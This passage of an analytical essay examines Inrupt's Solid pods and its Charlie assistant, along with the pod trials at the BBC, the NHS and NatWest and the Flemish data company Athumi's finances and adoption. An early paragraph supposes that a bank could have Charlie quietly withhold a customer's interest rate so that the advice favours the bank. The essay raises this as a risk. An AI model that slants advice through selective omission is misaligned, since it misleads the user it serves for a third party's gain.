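Charlie would also serve the interests of businesses such as banks, because Inrupt plans to supply it through them. Inrupt says it is also working with governments. A bank can have Charlie tuned for its customers and let it draw on their spending and income records. In return, the bank gets a new way to reach those customers and the right to ask them for more data.

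The bank's interests and Maya's often agree, since neither wants ChatGPT to know everything about her finances. They conflict when she has £20,000 in a savings account paying 1% and a rival bank offers 4%. Moving the money would earn her an extra £600 a year, but her bank would lose the deposit. Without making Charlie lie, the bank could have it leave her interest rate out of the data it selects, and the language model would give honest advice based on what it received. Maya's consent screen shows her what Charlie is about to send, so she is unlikely to notice what is missing. Charlie will also recommend which AI to use for each task, which gives its distributor another chance to influence the answer.

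Thompson asked the founders why anyone who distrusts an AI platform should trust Inrupt instead. Bruce replied that they won't need to, because an institution they already trust will run Charlie and Inrupt will never see the data. He gave the example of a bank, which people have to trust because it holds their money.

This is a reasonable answer about safekeeping. Banks have security teams and regulators, and they already know their customers' transactions. It is a weaker answer about advice, because people who trust a bank with their savings do not usually expect it to recommend a competitor. In the EDM Association's question-and-answer document *One copy of the truth* (July 2026), Inrupt and the Open Data Institute say that pod providers will earn trust through experience. Maya can learn from experience that her bank keeps her data safe, but, like Bob, she will learn little about whether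 the advice is biased.

It also matters where Charlie filters data. SXSW London's *Meet Charlie* (2026), the notice for a June session with the founders, promised to show users what data is being sent "before it leaves your device". Inrupt's post a week later said the filtering would happen before data leaves the pod, which the bank would host. In that case the bank's computers would handle Maya's unaltered records, and perhaps her questions too. Yao and Seyed Talebi (2024) avoided this with Casper, a browser extension that runs entirely on the user's device and removes sensitive information from questions. Inrupt's *Agentic Wallets* offers secure hardware enclaves in which even the infrastructure provider cannot read the data, but Inrupt has not said that Charlie will run in one.

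Meta may offer that protection first. It launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and people had downloaded it millions of times by the end of the month (Donevan, Ermyas and Pfeiffer, *Meta's Muse*, 2026). Each user gets a private virtual computer on Meta's infrastructure, and Meta can use the queries users send to its models unless they opt out. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta was aiming to release a version by the end of the year in which it cannot see what happens inside that computer. If Meta succeeds, letting people leave with their data would be a bigger advantage for Charlie than secrecy.

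That advantage also depends on the bank. The company running an Inrupt server controls which agents can reach its customers' data, which Devendran (2026) presents as a safety feature in *ESS Version 3.0*. An independent agent cannot connect until the operator adds it to an approved list. This keeps out malicious software, but a bank could also leave a competitor's assistant off the list, and Maya would have to move her pod to use that assistant. EDM Association plans a certification scheme for applications and pod providers, and hopes that hosts will accept certified applications instead of keeping their own lists.

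## Pods in use at Inrupt, the BBC and the Flemish government

Inrupt plans to distribute Charlie through banks, much as it already sells pods through organisations. Berners-Lee and Bruce launched the company in September 2018, and in November 2020 it released its Enterprise Solid Server, which lets an organisation host pods for many people. Anyone can use Solid's specifications for free, but Inrupt charges licence fees for commercial software with stronger security and better management tools, as Steve Lohr explained in the *New York Times* article *He Created the Web. Now He's Out to Remake the Digital World* (2021). Inrupt had raised about $20 million by then, and raised another $30 million that December. In its newer products, Inrupt presents the pod as a wallet, including one for AI agents.

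Pods are usually free to their owners because the organisation that hosts them pays. In return, that organisation can get better data. For example, a bank might receive a certified record of a customer's income instead of having to check a scanned payslip. But people can get a pod this way only if some institution expects to benefit from giving them one.

### The British trials

In 2020 Inrupt named four early users of its server: the BBC, the National Health Service (NHS), the bank NatWest and the Flemish government.

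The BBC's research and development department tried pods in two prototypes. BBC Together + Data Pod let people watch or listen to programmes in sync with friends elsewhere, and stored a record of what they had played in a pod. My PDS combined a person's viewing and listening data from the BBC, Netflix and Spotify into a profile that the person could edit and use to get recommendations. My PDS was the better test of Berners-Lee's claim that combined data is more useful, because none of the three companies holds the others' records. The watch parties hardly needed a pod, since the BBC runs the player and could have kept the same record in its own database.

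The NHS pilot, in Greater Manchester, was for people with dementia. Lohr reported that each patient's pod would contain an "All About Me" form, where the patient or a relative could record needs and preferences missing from the medical records. This is a good use for a pod, because carers from several organisations need the information and the family is often the only source of it. NatWest explored pods for customers going through life events, when people have to report the same change to many institutions.

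None of the three appears to have turned its trial into a regular service. That is weak evidence against pods, since large organisations drop many pilots because of budget or staffing. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, is a better test because its government set up a company to provide pods and has funded it for years.

### What Athumi promised and what it delivered

The Flemish government was testing Solid pods through Mijn Burgerprofiel, its online portal for citizens, before the region's data company, Athumi, existed, according to the Belgian IT magazine Computable. In *A Flemish Data Utility Company* (2022), Stijn Viaene, a professor at Vlerick Business School, welcomed the plan for the company but cautioned against underestimating its complexity. The Flemish parliament approved the plan unanimously in December 2022, and the region's minister-president, Jan Jambon, launched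 the company under the name Athumi on 4 May 2023.

Computable reported that Flanders was investing €20 million. Athumi aimed to have 5,000 companies and a million transactions by the end of the year, and to break even by 2026. It would supply the technology but not deal with citizens itself. Itsme, an app that Belgians use to prove their identity, was to provide the pods, according to Belga News Agency's *Flemish government launches data company Athumi*.

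By the end of 2023 Athumi had connected 5,332 companies and handled 913,000 transactions, so it beat one target and came close to the other. Most of this had little to do with pods. Athumi's *Jaarverslag 2023*, its annual report, describes three large platforms for exchanging data between organisations:

- KLIP tells people who are about to dig where the cables and pipes are. It received 283,229 requests in 2023.
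- VIP collects the official information that buyers and sellers of property need.
- GIPOD records roadworks, events and other uses of public space.

Athumi listed KLIP among its platforms for 2023, although it did not finish taking over KLIP from the government's digital agency until 1 January 2024. If Athumi counted each KLIP request as one transaction, KLIP accounted for almost a third of the total.

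The pod platform had one application in production, in which Athumi and the employment agency Randstad let people share a certified digital copy of their diploma for a particular job application. Other uses were planned or experimental. Several employment agencies joined a study on sharing proof of student status, four big banks joined one on energy certificates for homes, and a health project completed a proof of concept. Athumi supplied test environments to a research institute, the Flemish public broadcaster and a Dutch media consortium.

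Three years later, on 22 October 2026, the Belgian business newspaper *De Tijd* reported that Athumi still had no vault ready, despite tens of millions of euros in start-up capital, and that its losses were accumulating. According to the headline, reproduced in Drimble's *Elke Vlaming een datakluis* (2026), nothing had come of Jambon's dream of a vault for every Fleming. This is compatible with the Randstad project, in which an applicant could use Athumi's pod technology to send one document to one company. That is a much narrower use than a general store that any citizen can open and fill.

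### How much of Athumi's activity uses pods

Four months before that article, Athumi's chief executive and chief technology officer gave IT managers a much more positive account in the presentation *Sovereign Data Spaces* (De Vidts and Van Den Brande, 2026). They reported 13,396 connected organisations in seven sectors, 112 data streams and more than 23 million transactions, and put the benefits at €86.8 million against costs of €18.5 million. They also called pods "not a silver bullet" but "a powerful building block".

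The presentation does not break these totals down by platform or give the number of pods or pod transactions. Athumi's finances best indicate how much pods contribute, though they also need some interpretation.

Athumi's turnover for 2024 was €38.7 million, up from €289,387 in 2023, according to Companyweb's *Information about DNB*, which lists its filed accounts. Most of the 2024 turnover came from fees that municipalities charge for property information, which Athumi collects through VIP and passes on to them in full. The Vlaamse overheid, the Flemish public administration, budgeted €23.7 million for these fees in 2024. Subtracting them leaves about €15 million that Athumi could keep, which is the better measure of its business.

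The administration's account of the 2024 budget shows who paid. The budget total is slightly higher than the turnover in the filed accounts and still includes the municipal fees.

| Source of Athumi's sales receipts, 2024 | € million |
|---|---|
| Companies, mainly for VIP and KLIP | 34.88 |
| Companies, for consultancy and contributions | 1.62 |
| Households, for VIP and KLIP | 0.44 |
| Public bodies, for consultancy and contributions | 2.14 |
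| Total | 39.08 |

Athumi doesn't report income from pods separately. Any such income was probably part of the €3.8 million from consultancy and contributions, which also covered other work, such as GIPOD. Households paid only for property or cable information. People may still have used pods for free, but the household payments and the single application in production suggest that pods accounted for a very small share of Athumi's activity in 2024. The June 2026 figures show no sign of a large change since then, and *De Tijd*'s report suggests there hasn't been one.

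Athumi lost €4.3 million in 2023 and €0.8 million in 2024. The 2024 loss would have been about €6 million if Athumi had treated €5.2 million of development work on its platforms, including Solid, as an ordinary expense instead of recording it as an asset. The government also put in €9.5 million of capital that year. Added to the €24.3 million on the books at the end of 2023, this makes €33.8 million, well above the €20 million announced at the launch.

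In his policy note for 2024 to 2029, Jambon's successor set Athumi one performance indicator, the number of connected companies, with a target of 8,000 by the end of 2028 (Diependaele (2024), in *Digitalisering en Interne Dienstverlening Vlaamse overheid*). Judging by the June 2026 figure, Athumi has passed that target more than two years early. Athumi could do this without giving any citizen a pod, so the indicator would not have revealed the trouble with pods.

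### Why property data spread and pods did not

Attempts to explain the failure of personal data stores predate Solid. *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (2012), by Arvind Narayanan, Vincent Toubiana, Solon Barocas and colleagues, argues that such systems burden users with decisions, depend on standards that are hard to agree on, and struggle to match the convenience and economies of scale of central services. Critics of Solid have added that developers have no reason to support pods while few people own one, and people have no reason to get one while few applications support them.

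Flanders is an unusually good place to test this last explanation, because one company ran both VIP and the pod platform there in the same years. VIP had the same problem at the start, since notaries gain nothing from a property platform without municipalities on it and municipalities gain little if notaries ignore it. Athumi and its partners solved this by bringing in both groups together. They extended the platform to every Flemish municipality in 2023, and all notaries and estate agents joined through their professional bodies. From January 2024, every request for information about a property transfer had to go through VIP.

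VIP also had a steady supply of users who urgently needed the information and were willing to pay a fee for each request, because people sell homes every day and can't complete a sale without it. A Randstad applicant might share a diploma once every few years and could email a scan instead. No rule required employers to accept diplomas from pods, and a pod that held a diploma was of little other use to its owner.

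The shortage of users and applications convincingly explains the Flemish case, but the comparison also shows that a public authority can overcome such a shortage when it can require everyone to join. Compelling citizens to keep their data in pods would be harder to justify than compelling notaries to use a platform. A government could more reasonably require its own departments to make their records available to any pod. Athumi was to move in this direction in 2026 by connecting more government data sources to its pod platform, according to the Vlaamse overheid's *Beleids- en begrotingstoelichting Digitalisering en Facilitair Management*.

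### What Metcalfe's law predicts

Berners-Lee answers doubts about adoption by appealing to Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users, because *n* people can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or roughly *n*²/2 for large *n*. Each new pod would then make all the others more useful, and adoption would accelerate.

The same formula explains why the beginning is so hard. Suppose a million people might eventually use pods and 10,000 do so now. The network has 1% of its possible users but only 0.01% of its possible value. The law can also be written from the point of view of one person deciding whether to join:

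```
benefit to one member  =  k × n
joining is worthwhile when  k × n  >  c
```

Here *k* is what each other member is worth to her and *c* is the cost of joining, including her time. If *c* is €20 and *k* is a hundredth of a cent, joining makes sense only once the network has 200,000 members. Anyone who joins earlier is worse off, unless they have another reason to join or somebody pays them.

The law needs a small change for pods because their owners connect mainly to applications. The number of useful connections is closer to the number of owners multiplied by the number of applications. Doubling both quadruples the connections, which is the growth Berners-Lee hopes for. With no applications, even a million pods have no value, and with only one, as in Flanders in 2023, doubling the owners only doubles the connections.

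Incompatible data formats reduce the value further. If the users split into *k* equal groups that cannot read each other's data, the total value falls from *n*² to *n*²/*k*. Ten groups would together be worth a tenth as much as one network of the same size. Adoption therefore depends heavily on agreement about how to store even something as simple as a name.

Metcalfe's law probably overstates both the difficulty and the reward. Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly argued in *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006) that most possible connections are worth little, and proposed that value grows in proportion to *n* log *n*. Under their formula, the 10,000 early users would have about 0.67% of the final value, much more than under Metcalfe's law, and the later growth in value would accelerate less.

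The web also began with almost no sites or readers, yet it still grew. It was useful even when it covered only CERN, because staff could look up colleagues' phone numbers on it. Pods need a similar use, a task helpful enough that people would keep a pod for that alone. The NHS form for dementia patients might have been one, because it would have helped even if only the patient's own carers could read it. Charlie is Inrupt's latest attempt to find such a task.

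### Who gives up data, and who gains

Another explanation is that companies have no reason to give up data that earns them money or keeps customers from leaving. Advertising platforms have the most to lose, and none was among Inrupt's four early users, which were two public services, a bank and a government.

Athumi's annual report includes an optimistic answer to this objection, that if companies could have access to people's data without being responsible for it, "they'd take that in a heartbeat". The Flemish projects support the claim that companies want access, since Randstad, the other employment agencies and the banks were interested in receiving reliable data from somebody else. But in the diploma and energy projects, that data was to come from official records. The projects give no reason to think that a company will give up its own valuable data. The BBC's My PDS prototype did draw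 on data from commercial rivals, but that is different from Netflix or Spotify agreeing to store their records in users' pods.

Diplomas and energy certificates would help the kind of AI assistant that Berners-Lee wants with a few formal tasks. To have as much information about a person as the 2017 Charlie had about Bob, it would also need records of their purchases, messages and exercise, which are mostly held by companies that gain from keeping them.

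### Consent, development and changing standards

Narayanan and colleagues' worry about the burden on users is harder to test because few people have used pods for long. An applicant who shares one diploma with one agency has an easy decision, but someone with a full pod and thirty applications would face many more, with less idea of what each one involves. Inrupt's answer is to let an assistant make more of these decisions, but the user then has to trust its choices.

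People must also trust whoever provides the pod. In his policy note, Diependaele cites a 2023 survey by the research institute imec in which only 19% of Flemish people trusted the government to handle personal data carefully. Leaving contact with citizens to itsme may have been a sensible response to this distrust. Low trust could equally make people want more control over their data, so we cannot tell from the survey whether low trust helps or hurts pods.

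Lohr reported in 2021 that some software developers found Solid too academic for mainstream use and doubted that it would be fast enough. Athumi's test environments addressed the first complaint by including all the necessary components and training. The company had the equivalent of almost 60 full-time staff at the end of 2023 and rolled out VIP to the whole region, so it could evidently manage a large software project. Its slow progress with pods may reflect problems specific to Solid, or it may mean that nobody wanted the product enough to pay for finishing it. Athumi's published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

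Companies also have reason to wait because software they build now may need rewriting when W3C finishes the Linked Web Storage standard. This can't be the main reason the British trials led nowhere, because they began years before W3C set up its working group. The uncertainty hasn't deterred every customer either. By November 2024 Dutch media companies had given Athumi its first foreign order for pods, according to Diependaele, and in June 2026 De Vidts and Van Den Brande were presenting "media sector controlled pods" alongside government ones. The label presumably refers to who runs the pods, but it is odd for a technology meant to put individuals in control.
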